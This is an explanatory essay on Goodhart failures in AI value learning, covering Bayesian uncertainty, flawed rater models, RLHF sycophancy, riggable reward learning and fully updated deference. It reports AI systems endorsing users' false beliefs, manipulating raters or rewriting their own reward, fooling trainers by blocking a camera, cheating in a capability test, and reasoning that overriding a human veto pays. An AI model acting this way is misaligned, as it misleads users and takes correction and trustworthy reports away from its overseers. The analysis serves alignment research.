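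He also thinks a system could learn how overconfident its designers are. In one of his examples, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag. Its designers penalise it for running over a baby, so it crushes some vases instead. They then tell it that they probably value one object in twelve. After it has crushed too many things, they change this to one in nine, and later to one in six. In hindsight, they value one in three. A robot that noticed each estimate was too low could go straight to one in three, and so be more careful with unfamiliar objects than its designers told it to be.

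According to *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong's approach fails if the list of candidates leaves out something important, because no amount of uncertainty about the items on the list will protect what was left out. Putting a variable in the wrong category is also dangerous. For example, if a summary has no value unless it is accurate, but the designers enter accuracy as one good feature among many, the assistant will give up accuracy in return for enough style. Getting the number of important variables somewhat wrong does much less damage. So designers can be careless about some things, but they need to know which variables matter and roughly how.

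### A mixture of imperfect functions

Demski's reply starts from the intuition that once the system has stopped learning, its probabilities are fixed, so the weighted average of its value functions is just another value function. If a function that is nearly right can fail under hard optimisation, it isn't obvious why an average of several such functions would be safe. The average may be closer to what people want than any single guess, and so may withstand more optimisation, but Demski regards this as a difference of degree.

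Suppose the summary assistant considers four hypotheses about what readers want, and under each one every summary has a value from 0 to 1. The true hypothesis, that readers want accuracy, has a probability of 0.4. Three rival hypotheses, that they want brevity, liveliness or reassurance, have 0.2 each. A careful, dull summary gets 1 for accuracy and 0 for everything else, so its expected value is 0.4. A short, lively and comforting falsehood gets 0 for accuracy and 1 for everything else, so its expected value is 0.6. The assistant publishes the falsehood, even though it considers accuracy the most likely of the four.

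In Demski's first rough analysis, the true function is guaranteed to influence the result only if its probability is above one half. If accuracy had a probability of 0.6, the most accurate summary would score at least 0.6 and a completely inaccurate one at most 0.4, so the winner would need at least a third of the maximum score for accuracy. Below one half there is no such minimum. He expects better results in practice than in this worst case, because plausible hypotheses come from the same data and will agree about a great deal. But they will agree mostly about familiar options, and a powerful optimiser is likely to search among unfamiliar ones, where some hypotheses may give extremely high scores.

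A Bayesian could answer that the assistant made no mistake. By its own probabilities, readers had a 60% chance of wanting the falsehood, and no other choice had a higher expected value. Demski accepts this answer if the probabilities are objectively right, or if they express exactly what the designers believe. An actual system would have only an approximation that its designers hoped was good enough, and he asks what "good enough" would have to mean.

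One commenter argues that a system this uncertain would ask before acting. In the example, a question that revealed the true hypothesis would raise the expected value by up to 0.4, because the assistant could then always choose a summary with a value of 1. This is an advantage over a fixed loss function. Demski agrees that uncertainty would lead the system to investigate, but only up to a point. Eventually the drawbacks of asking another question outweigh the expected benefit, or the system can gather no evidence that distinguishes the remaining hypotheses. It then optimises the mixture of those hypotheses.

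### Calibration and realizability

Demski's technical objection is that Bayesian learning does not guarantee calibration. A system is calibrated if its estimates are not systematically too high or too low at any given score. Such a system largely avoids regressional Goodhart, because even its highest estimates are right on average.

Suppose the assistant considers only two hypotheses about its liveliest summaries, that readers approve of 60% of them or of 90%, and the true figure is 50%. More evidence makes the assistant surer of 60%, since that is closer to the truth. It keeps overestimating approval by ten percentage points, no matter how many summaries readers judge. Anyone who kept a record of its predictions and the outcomes would notice the error, and a calibrated learner would correct it.

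Such corrections can also affect decisions. In Demski's example, options with expected values above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated system lowers its estimates for them, which leaves options with expected values of around 0.989 ranked highest. If those also turn out to be worth less than estimated, it corrects again. He notes that such a rule applies to the system's overall estimates and is hard to express as one more hypothesis about the world. Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, has good calibration properties even though nobody has given it a satisfying Bayesian interpretation.

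Calibration gives limited protection against extremal Goodhart, because a system can detect bias in its estimates only after many of them have failed, and by definition it has rarely encountered extreme cases. Correcting the bias eventually is not enough if a single failure would be disastrous.

The assistant with two hypotheses went wrong because neither was true. Many guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on realizability, the assumption that one of the learner's hypotheses is correct. Without it, a learner may not even settle on the least bad answer. Suppose the true approval rate is 50% and the hypotheses are 40% and 60%. Each approval then raises the odds on 60% by the same factor that each rejection lowers them. After 1,000 judgements, the assistant will typically favour one hypothesis by odds of thousands to one. With enough further evidence it will become just as sure of the other,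 and it will keep switching indefinitely.

No real system can add enough hypotheses to cover every possibility. According to *Against strong bayesianism*, an ideal Bayesian would need a hypothesis for every possible way the universe could be, and would have to simulate each of those universes to learn from evidence. Demski adds that the system is itself a small part of the world it is trying to describe, so the world will always be more complicated than the system's explicit model. He also doubts whether people have a true utility function for any hypothesis about their values to match.

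Without realizability, Bayesian learning loses its general guarantee, and designers would most want that guarantee when optimisation is hard. This doesn't show that Bayesian learning usually fails. People regularly use models that are false in detail, often with good results.

### Why diminishing returns matter

In the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Armstrong disputed the claim that a true function with a probability below one half might get nothing. He said the claim holds only if the function is roughly linear in resources, so that each additional unit is worth about as much as the one before.

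Suppose a system must divide one unit of resources between a true function with a probability of 0.3 and a rival with a probability of 0.7. Let x be the share that goes to the true function. If both functions are linear, the expected value is 0.3x + 0.7(1 − x), which is highest when x is 0, so the true function gets nothing. If the value of each share is instead its logarithm, the system maximises 0.3 log x + 0.7 log(1 − x). At the maximum, the last bit of resources must add the same expected value on either side, so 0.3/x equals 0.7/(1 − x). This makes x 0.3, so the true function gets a share equal to its probability.

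The logarithm has this effect because it falls without limit as the share approaches zero, so the system can always gain by moving a little from the well-supplied side to the side that has almost nothing. The square roots in Armstrong's 2018 model have a similar but milder effect and would give the true function about 0.16.

The true function's own diminishing returns protect it. If the true function is logarithmic and the rival is linear, x rises to about 0.43. If the true function is linear and the rival is logarithmic, x is 0 again. Armstrong thinks the favourable case is realistic, because people lose far more when something they need disappears than when they get slightly less of it. The same reasoning can correct the summary assistant's choice. If the accuracy hypothesis rates a falsehood at −1 instead of 0, the expected value of the comforting falsehood falls from 0.6 to 0.2, which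 is below that of the careful summary.

How much protection this gives depends on the scale of the functions. Suppose the true function is still logarithmic but the linear rival measures value in units 100 times as large. The true function's share then falls from 0.43 to about 0.004, and people who depended on those resources might not notice the difference between that and zero. Designers can put every function on a common scale, but they have to choose the scale, and each method introduces some distortion.

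Demski agreed that the analysis needed further assumptions, but he was reluctant to make them about resources and preferred to ask how far hypotheses learned from the same data could conflict. He also pointed out that a system could raise each function to the power of its probability and maximise the product, rather than a weighted sum. For positive values, this is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of logarithms, so even linear functions would get shares equal to their probabilities in the example above. The system would never choose an option with zero value under one hypothesis if another option had positive value under all of them. But even a very improbable hypothesis could then rule out an option by assigning it zero, and Demski acknowledged that the proposal probably has problems of its own.

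### Values defined by a procedure

Armstrong fully agreed that his approach needs realizability, but he defines human values as the output of a procedure rather than as a hidden function that the system has to discover. The designers choose normative assumptions, which specify how each observation of human behaviour should change the estimated values, and whatever the procedure produces from the evidence counts as correct. The correct values are then among the hypotheses by definition, provided the set of hypotheses includes everything the procedure might produce.

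This ensures realizability, but it makes the choice of procedure decisive. If the procedure treats raters' scores as correct, their tendency to score more harshly before lunch becomes part of the definition of a good summary, and no later evidence can show that this was a mistake.

Armstrong's remaining reply concerned the complexity of the world. People have meta-preferences, which are preferences about what their values should be and how to apply them, and many of these are conditional. People don't need to foresee every problem, as long as their meta-preferences define something that would recognise a problem when it arose. For example, readers can't list every way a summary might mislead them, but they can say that any way of leaving them with false beliefs is bad. This makes the task much smaller, but the system must still recognise a false belief in circumstances nobody has described.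 Armstrong himself added a warning to the argument.

Demski conceded that defining values by a procedure justifies a kind of realizability, and said he might change his mind after more thought. His intuition was still that designers would build a more robust procedure if they did not assume realizability, partly because their set of hypotheses may be too small and partly because humans do not exactly have a utility function. He objected that nobody had made a clear case that maximising expected value is safe, though he did not claim that it is wrong. By the end, the participants agreed that information about uncertainty and diminishing returns reduces Goodhart failures, but they did not settle whether it can eliminate them.

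### Coverage of the four variants

The two sides were often discussing different kinds of failure.

| Variant | Armstrong's position | Demski's position |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Correct uncertainty removes it | Calibrated learning largely deals with it, but Bayesian learning may not be calibrated |
| Extremal | A system that expects relationships to change will be more cautious | Calibration gives little protection in cases the system has rarely seen |
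| Causal | Not treated separately | Deliberately set aside |
| Adversarial | The 2018 model does not really handle it | Seems to require randomised choice |

David Manheim, who helped classify the variants, defended Armstrong's approach for causal Goodhart without an adversary. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether readers like information or length. An informative summary tends to be long, so it does well under both hypotheses, while padding does well under only one. More generally, acting on the real cause tends to improve the measures that depend on it, but changing one of those measures directly need not improve the others. A system that is uncertain about the cause therefore favours options that act on the real one. Demski replied with the example of a system that is evenly split between wanting paperclips and wanting staples. If an object that serves as both is less efficient to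 make than either, the system will produce only one. Manheim's argument works only if the hypotheses share a cause, which is plausible for information and length but not for every pair of goals.

Adversaries are a harder problem for expected value maximisation. A commenter on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* describes a vehicle that must cross ground an opponent has mined. In the simplest case, there are two roads and one mine. If the opponent can predict the vehicle's route, the mine will be on it. If the vehicle chooses by tossing a coin, it hits the mine only half the time. But a system that maximises expected value has no reason to toss a coin, because a random choice between two options is never worth more than the better of them. To account for the benefit, it has to model how the opponent will respond to its way of choosing, which requires game theory as well as probabilities.

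Demski thinks the adversary could arise inside the system, because a search through a rich enough set of hypotheses may find some that describe agents with goals of their own. The adversary could also be hypothetical, since designers may want a worst-case guarantee and it is convenient to analyse the worst case as if an opponent had chosen it. He finds one form of randomised choice promising, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted set of options. The more certain its designers are about the value function, the smaller they can safely make that fraction. This informs his view that uncertainty justifies only a limited amount of optimisation, however accurately a system represents it.

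## The same problem in learning how to learn values

Any procedure for learning values, including Armstrong's, needs an interpretation model, which is an assumption about what people's feedback shows about their values. Designers usually write this model once and never let the system revise it, so it is a fixed choice at level 3.

### Behaviour does not determine values

Without further assumptions, designers cannot avoid that choice by having the system infer people's values and biases together, however much behaviour it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a choice of action for every situation. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases.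 An observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

Suppose a rater always picks the accurate summary over the lively one. At least three descriptions fit.

| Planner | Reward for accuracy | Reward for liveliness | Summary picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Accurate |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Accurate |
| Indifferent: picks the accurate one whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Accurate |

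To please this rater, an assistant should write accurate summaries in the first case and inaccurate ones in the second, and in the third it doesn't matter which it writes. Further observation won't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking the rater won't help either, because an answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational rater who wanted inaccurate summaries would ask for accurate ones.

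Every possible reward function fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a system does, there is a reward function that fits the evidence and under which the system falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

Results like this are known as no-free-lunch theorems, and a preference for simple explanations normally gets round them. Demski gave this preference, Occam's razor, as an example of a rule that is a good start at nearly every level. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it isn't enough here. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Any such program determines the person's behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. A few more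 lines of code turn that behaviour into a useless description, such as "ignores all rewards and does exactly this" or "wants to do exactly this". So the useless descriptions are always nearly as short as the shortest available. The anti-rational description is also about as short as the rational one, since it only adds two minus signs.

The proof holds for programming languages that can express these operations briefly, as any sensible language can. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description people would consider reasonable is much longer than the useless ones, because its planner has to record people's biases in detail, including the size of each effect. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is right, Occam's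 razor favours the useless descriptions over the reasonable one.

People often guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Armstrong later built these normative assumptions into his procedure. One obvious assumption, that people are not anti-rational, rules out the most absurd description. Value learning is therefore still possible under the theorem, but the designers have to supply part of level 3, and they can't use behavioural data to check whether they got it right, however much they collect.

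### How a rule for reading choices turns bias into value

The usual assumption is that people mostly choose what they want and make random mistakes. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × reward), where the rationality parameter β controls how consistent people are. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the option with the higher reward. For a choice between two summaries, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the first equals β times its reward minus the reward of the second, with β multiplying the whole difference.

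Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good summaries 60% of the time, because length looks like effort. They would reject this bias if someone pointed it out. The logarithm of 0.6/0.4 is 0.405, so the model estimates that the longer summary is better by 0.405/β. More comparisons make this estimate more precise but don't remove the bias. Suppose the same raters also miss many factual errors, so they pick an accurate summary over an otherwise identical inaccurate one only 58% of the time. The model then assigns accuracy a value of 0.323/β, and ranks a longer, inaccurate summary above a shorter, accurate one.

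A different β would rescale both numbers and leave the ranking unchanged. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods treat β as one fixed number, which assumes that people's departures from their true preferences are uniform noise. The paper proposes adjusting β to weight each comparison by how faithful it is likely to be. A β near zero for comparisons where length differs would remove the bias in the example, but setting it that way requires knowing that length is the problem.

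Training then magnifies the mistake. When designers use a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each output by exp(k × reward), where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose β is 1 and the base model writes long and short summaries equally often. The raters' 60% preference for long summaries is odds of 1.5, so with k = 10 the odds of a long summary rise by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The trained model then writes long summaries about 98% of the time.

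Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. For each prompt, they pair every response that agrees with the user with every response that corrects the user, and average the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If raters' choices fit the Boltzmann formula, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this number is positive, and gentle optimisation then makes the model more sycophantic. The number can be negative even if raters lean towards agreement in most pairs. For example, if they prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but prefer the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the average is about −0.09, and the reward slightly favours correction.

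To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger sample made agreement more likely on those prompts and less likely on the others. This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies whatever tilt the reward has, but weaker evidence that the tilt came from raters, because a reward model might also fail to recognise a correct answer.

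Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing responses to keep sycophancy at the base model's level. This requires an automatic detector of agreement, which is another proxy, and they warn that a model trained against it may exploit its errors.

Hiring more raters does not remove a bias they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues analytically that distortions caused by raters' condition, such as distress, can survive averaging when many of them work under the same conditions. Its numbers are illustrative, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. The same reasoning applies to hunger, since raters who all eat at one o'clock will all be hungry at noon.

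An interpretation model can also be wrong about which options people had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who cannot properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages and buys the flashy one. A robot that doesn't realise this learns that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the person's choice is, under their true reward, the worst of the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what they want.

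### Means mistaken for ends

A more common misreading arises because people judge a situation partly by where it will lead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes a state's reward, or how good it is in itself, from its value, which also counts the rewards likely to follow. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may love vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell the difference will serve more vegetables even to someone who dislikes them, when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

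Marklund and colleagues construct a three-state example in which this error is as bad as possible, even though the system still gets credit for doing things people consider useful. A common state has a reward of 0, and a system trying to leave it succeeds only with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on. Moving on leads to the goal, which has a large reward M, and then back to the common state.

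Take ε = 0.01 and M = 100. A system that always moves on takes 102 steps per round on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, because reaching it is a sign of progress. Moving on then earns about 1.03 per step under the proxy, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5, so an optimiser stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing between reward and value has this result in the example once M is large enough and ε small enough.

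They also show how a common learning method produces the mixture. Raters compare short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they judge each clip by its total reward. Suppose the raters also count the value of the state in which the clip ends. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state, then with unlimited data the learned reward is the value function, apart from a constant. In the example with ε = 0.01, optimising this learned reward leads to the worst outcome whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

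A similar problem arose in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a learned reward function. To finish the level, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high for climbing, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues worry about less trivial cases, such as an AI therapist for obsessive–compulsive disorder. If the AI gets credit each time a patient resists washing their hands for a minute, and cured patients leave, it may earn the most credit by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

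The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect problems wherever the goal can be reached only rarely and a useful but unrewarding step can be repeated often. They concede that their exact definition of mixing is probably too strict for real systems. An interpretation model that also estimated what raters expect to happen next might separate means from ends, but in the example it would have to do so almost perfectly.

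### How accurate an interpretation model has to be

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters a great deal whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred values. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this cannot be guaranteed in general. It measures the distance between two reward functions from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. For any interpretation model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann model, two reward functions with a distance close to 1 can lead to almost identical behaviour.

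In the simplest case, one rater chooses the shorter summary 50.1% of the time and another chooses it 49.9% of the time. By the Boltzmann model they want opposite things, and a tiny error in the observed behaviour would lead us to mistake one for the other. This mistake does the raters little harm if they barely care about length, but more if they care and were too tired to choose consistently.

Skalse and Abate find that any error, however small, in the assumptions about how steeply people discount the future or how actions lead to outcomes also removes the guarantee. Only errors in β are always harmless by their measure, because they only change the scale of the inferred rewards. These are worst-case results, and they note that a learner might avoid some of these failures by considering fewer reward functions, provided the true one is still among them.

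Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a tiny bias can cause a huge error, but only by placing the bias at exactly the actions the learner observes, which they consider unlikely in practice. They then assume strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further never makes them more likely to pick vanilla. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward function's parameters is at most a constant times the KL divergence between people's actual behaviour and the assumed behaviour. Improving the interpretation model therefore lowers this upper bound on the error. In their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors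 in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate object that log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that closeness in parameters means little, since two reward functions can be very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues say they cannot limit the harm done when a system optimises the inferred reward somewhere new, because some environments, including the three-state example, amplify small disagreements. So their result is a good reason to keep improving interpretation models, but it doesn't make it safe to optimise hard for what those models infer.

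The learner's model of a person can matter more than how irrational the person is. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares a learner that knows a person's type of irrationality with one that always assumes Boltzmann choices. Using the wrong model did far more damage than the differences between types of irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person who walks to a small nearby reward may not see the larger one further away, but the Boltzmann learner concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. Raters also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives guarantees for inferring what such a person wants, but they depend on Boltzmann-like assumptions. Knowing only that the person's choices eventually become about as good as the best fixed strategy isn't enough.

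### Learners that influence what they learn

A system that acts while it is still learning can change its evidence, which the systems discussed so far only receive. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. The banker's reward function gives 10 for being a banker, and the doctor's gives 1 for being a doctor. The child wants to score well on whichever function it ends up with.

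| What the child expects | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with equal chances of banker and doctor | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | May change the answer, but not its probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

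In general, the learning rule gives each reward function a probability after any sequence of actions and observations. A policy's expected reward function is the average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities and then averaged over everything that might happen under that policy. Learning is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same for every policy, and riggable otherwise. Learning is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system cannot change, so the system learns by finding out those facts.

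In the riggable case the child asks the mother. It would do so even if asking her lost it 1 point under either reward function, because 9 is still more than 1, so it would accept a certain loss under both functions to be judged by the easier one. A riggable learner may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where both parents would say "doctor", and where an agent that asked neither kept an even mixture of the two functions. It learned to avoid both parents and go straight for the money. This was worth 4.9 under the mixture, but −0.1 under the doctor's function, which was the correct one.

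Unriggable learning is safer but can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions for white and black, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a one-half chance of applying, so the learning is unriggable. But the agent gains by swapping, because losing is much easier than winning.

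The summary assistant could similarly send its weakest summaries to the most generous raters, or flatter raters until they scored everything highly. This manipulation is a failure at level 3, because the learning rule counts the resulting scores as evidence of what people want. Wireheading is the extreme case. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour's time, but the agent could then write its own function and put it in the envelope.

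Armstrong and colleagues suggest referring instead to the function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but it learns nothing about what it should maximise by doing so. This makes the learning uninfluenceable, though not necessarily correct. In the grid world, the researchers stipulated that the mother's answer was the right one, but designers of a real system would have to decide whose answers count and under what conditions. They also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to prevent manipulation therefore have to settle much more in advance, which leaves them less room to correct mistakes.

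### When a system has finished learning

Uncertainty can leave that room open at first, because an unsure system has a reason to ask before it acts, as Van Roy suggests King Midas's genie should have done. This reason weakens as the system learns.

Suppose a plan is worth 1 if people want it and −1 if they don't, and the system gives a probability of 0.6 that they do. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 0.2. If people can veto the plan, and do so only when they don't want it, the expected value rises to 0.6, so the system has a good reason to let them. If more evidence raises the probability to 0.999, going ahead is worth 0.998 and allowing a veto is worth 0.999. But if people mistakenly veto even 1% of the plans they want, allowing a veto is worth only about 0.989, and the system does better by its own calculation if it overrides them.

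Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a system has learned everything its rule allows, its uncertainty gives it no further reason to accept correction. This may do little harm if the rule is right, since the system would override people only when they were mistaken about their own wishes. But a system with the wrong rule becomes confident in the wrong values, and people lose their influence over it when they need to correct it.

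This could happen with the raters who favoured length. After thousands of comparisons, the assistant is practically certain that longer summaries are better. If a rater then picks a short summary, that is one choice against thousands, and the assistant's Boltzmann model treats it as noise. If people say that they disown their preference for length, a rule that learns only from choices cannot use the statement.

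This argument applies to systems that accept correction only because doing so raises expected value. Designers could try to secure obedience in some other way, or make the system unable to resist.

### From level 3 to every level

In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski argues that wireheading, manipulation and the no-free-lunch results make it plausible that "we have the same problem one level up", where an imperfect standard for learning values can again do great damage.

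Armstrong and Mindermann proved part of this. Behaviour and simplicity together cannot determine values, so designers have to add an assumption. The proof also applies above level 3 in one respect, because what people say about their own biases, or about good ways to learn, is behaviour too. An anti-rational reading fits those statements as well as it fits a person's choice of summary. Collecting feedback at level 4 can therefore move the assumption to a higher level but cannot remove it.

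There is also a proof that a slightly wrong interpretation model can lead to terrible results in some constructed cases. Whether the models designers actually use are wrong in such damaging ways is an empirical question. The sycophantic reward models and the agent on the ladder suggest that some are, while experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that many errors stay small.

Demski claims only that the problem plausibly repeats at every further level, and this is an extrapolation. The experiments all concern level 3 or below. The assumption needed at level 5 might be so modest that designers could state it correctly, or a mistake there might barely affect what the system does. A mistake there might also distort everything beneath it, as the discount for scores given before lunch would if a bad rule produced it. If mistakes have less effect at each further level, designers could stop at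 some level and specify it by hand, but none of these theorems shows that the effect shrinks.

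## Where the chain of levels can end

Designers cannot write an infinite series of rules, each judging the one below it, so a real system needs something that ends the chain or makes its length harmless. They could stop at a fixed rule that is good enough, or put a slow but reliable test above the whole chain. They could combine people's preferences level by level, starting from the top. They could let the chain run forever, provided its answers converge. Or they could deny that there are true values for the chain to reach.

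### A fixed rule that is good enough

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher who reviewed Demski's proposal in a newsletter, doubts that a system needs to learn at every level. He thinks designers can probably specify a way of interpreting feedback that is wrong in places but still leads to good outcomes.

One reason is that a training rule differs from the system it produces. Designers could use the crude Boltzmann model to train a language model, and that model could still learn to interpret instructions sensibly by working out what the speaker probably meant. People use the same common sense to understand "this summary is bad" and "raters judge harshly before lunch". The trained model might too, even though its designers fixed the rule at level 3 and never mentioned level 4. Shah accepts that the model might learn something other than the intended skill, but he regards that as a separate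 problem from a lack of levels.

Shah doesn't look for a method that works however capable a system becomes, either. He agrees with Demski that any fixed interpretation of feedback would eventually fail. But he expects some interpretations to work for systems well beyond human ability, and people could use those systems to design the next generation. He cares that designers can notice when a method stops working, repair it and carry on.

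For example, the summary assistant could have a whitelist of the kinds of article it may summarise freely. For anything else, it would print the article's opening paragraph. A list that is too short makes the assistant less useful but not dangerous, and the designers can lengthen it as they learn. The assistant can still misjudge whether an article is of a kind on the list.

Demski replied that the Boltzmann model illustrates his worry. It treats the most common choice as the best one, so a powerful system would draw badly wrong conclusions wherever people choose wrongly more often than correctly. Shah agreed and recommended updating the model as systems improve.

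The dispute was then about whether designers would update it in time. Demski wants methods to be robust to scale, so that they keep working even if the system is more capable than expected. He pointed out that GPT-3 could imitate many kinds of people, so its performance in any one role understated what it could do. Designers who underestimate a system may rely on checks that it can defeat.

Shah answered that Demski was starting from a point where the designers had already failed. Before releasing a system, they can inspect its reasoning, test it in hypothetical situations and use earlier versions to help examine later ones. He expects any harmful tendency that these checks miss to have little effect, because otherwise the designers would have noticed it. He also thinks they can find methods with enough margin to keep working after computing power or data grows by orders of magnitude. Demski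 conceded that arguments meant to hold at every scale are also hard to make.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol partly supports both Demski and Shah. METR could not reliably measure the model's ability, as Demski would fear. But it did catch the model cheating, and Shah's approach depends on catching failures of that kind. That approach becomes much riskier if systems learn to hide their failures.

This answer keeps a fixed loss function in each system and leaves the higher levels to people, who judge the results and choose a better rule for the next system. Demski expects people to automate that job eventually, just as they went from writing behaviour by hand to training it.

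### A slow test above the chain

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen describes systems in which a slow, reliable standard (the outer loss) keeps a faster but fallible one (the inner loss) in check. Evolution produced brains that learn within a lifetime, but natural selection still acts on the results. A company makes millions of decisions using forecasts and targets that may be badly wrong, and if they are wrong for long enough, the company goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy can end a chain of rules because it doesn't depend on anyone's theory of good management.

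Such a test is reliable but provides little information. A bankruptcy gives a single yes-or-no answer about all those decisions together and doesn't show which ones caused it. An outer test is therefore better for judging a few general rules than many particular acts. If each result rules out half the candidates, ten results are enough to choose among about 1,000 learning rules, whereas judging 1,000 unrelated decisions would take at least 1,000 results.

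For selection to produce steady improvement, the survivors must also be able to copy themselves. Branwen argues that companies vary and die but cannot reproduce reliably. As a result, the average company seems little more efficient than it was 50 years ago, apart from gains due to new technology. Cultures rarely die out, and their practices change quickly, so selection does little to improve them. Farming methods still became fairly good because farmers get regular feedback with clear causes, but hardly any traditional medicine works. AI systems have an advantage because people can copy software exactly.

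It is harder to say what could do for values what bankruptcy does for companies. A news service could count how many readers of the assistant's summaries cancel their subscriptions, but readers may keep paying for summaries that flatter them. Bankruptcy itself only shows whether a company can pay its debts, which doesn't tell us whether its products are good for anyone. A better candidate is careful human judgement, applied to a few cases at great expense. An editor might check one summary in a thousand against the article's sources, then ask readers a month later whether it had misled them.

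Charlie Steiner, who writes about value learning, discusses this kind of intensive supervision in *Goodhart: Endgame*. If trainers reward dolphins for each piece of litter they collect, the dolphins may learn to tear litter into smaller pieces. The trainers can prevent this by inspecting the whole pool before giving a reward. In general, the evaluation should make cheating harder than doing the task honestly. Steiner expects this to work while people understand what the system is doing, and to fail dramatically once they don't. In one experiment, a robot that people were training to pick up a ball fooled them by putting its hand between the ball and the camera.

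An outer test also works by letting failures happen. When one company fails, others remain, but people may not get a second chance after a sufficiently powerful AI system fails. Designers could run restricted trials first, but a system that does well in a trial may still fail outside it.

A defender could reply that a rough test is still useful if it applies only weak selection. Choosing one learning rule in 1,000 puts far less pressure on the editor's judgement than training a system directly on it. This advantage disappears if the system can recognise when the editor is checking. The outer test therefore moves the fixed standard outside the system, where it is harder to exploit but still only a proxy for what people value.

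### Preferences combined from the top down

Armstrong accepts that designers must supply some assumptions, and in his research agenda he looks for them in people's preferences about their own preferences. The basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. A system would find these comparisons in people's mental models and sort them by level. Preferences about how to combine preferences would adjust the method of combining them, and preferences about other preferences would adjust the weights of those other preferences. The system would then combine the adjusted basic preferences into a single utility function.

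Suppose that when people compare summaries, they give accuracy a weight of 3 and length a weight of 4, so a long, inaccurate summary beats a short, accurate one. They also believe, with a weight of 3, that length should not matter in itself. At the top level, they believe that a preference should count for less if people state it inconsistently. Their weights for length have a standard deviation of 2, compared with 0.5 for accuracy.

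The calculation below is modelled on Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning*, in which higher-level preferences can reduce the weights of lower-level ones, but not below zero.

| Step | Weight of accuracy | Weight of length |
|---|---|---|
| People's direct comparisons | 3 | 4 |
| Subtract 3 from length, which should not matter in itself | 3 | 1 |
| Also subtract each standard deviation | 2.5 | 0 |
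| Mix the last two results in the ratio 3 to 1 | 2.875 | 0.75 |

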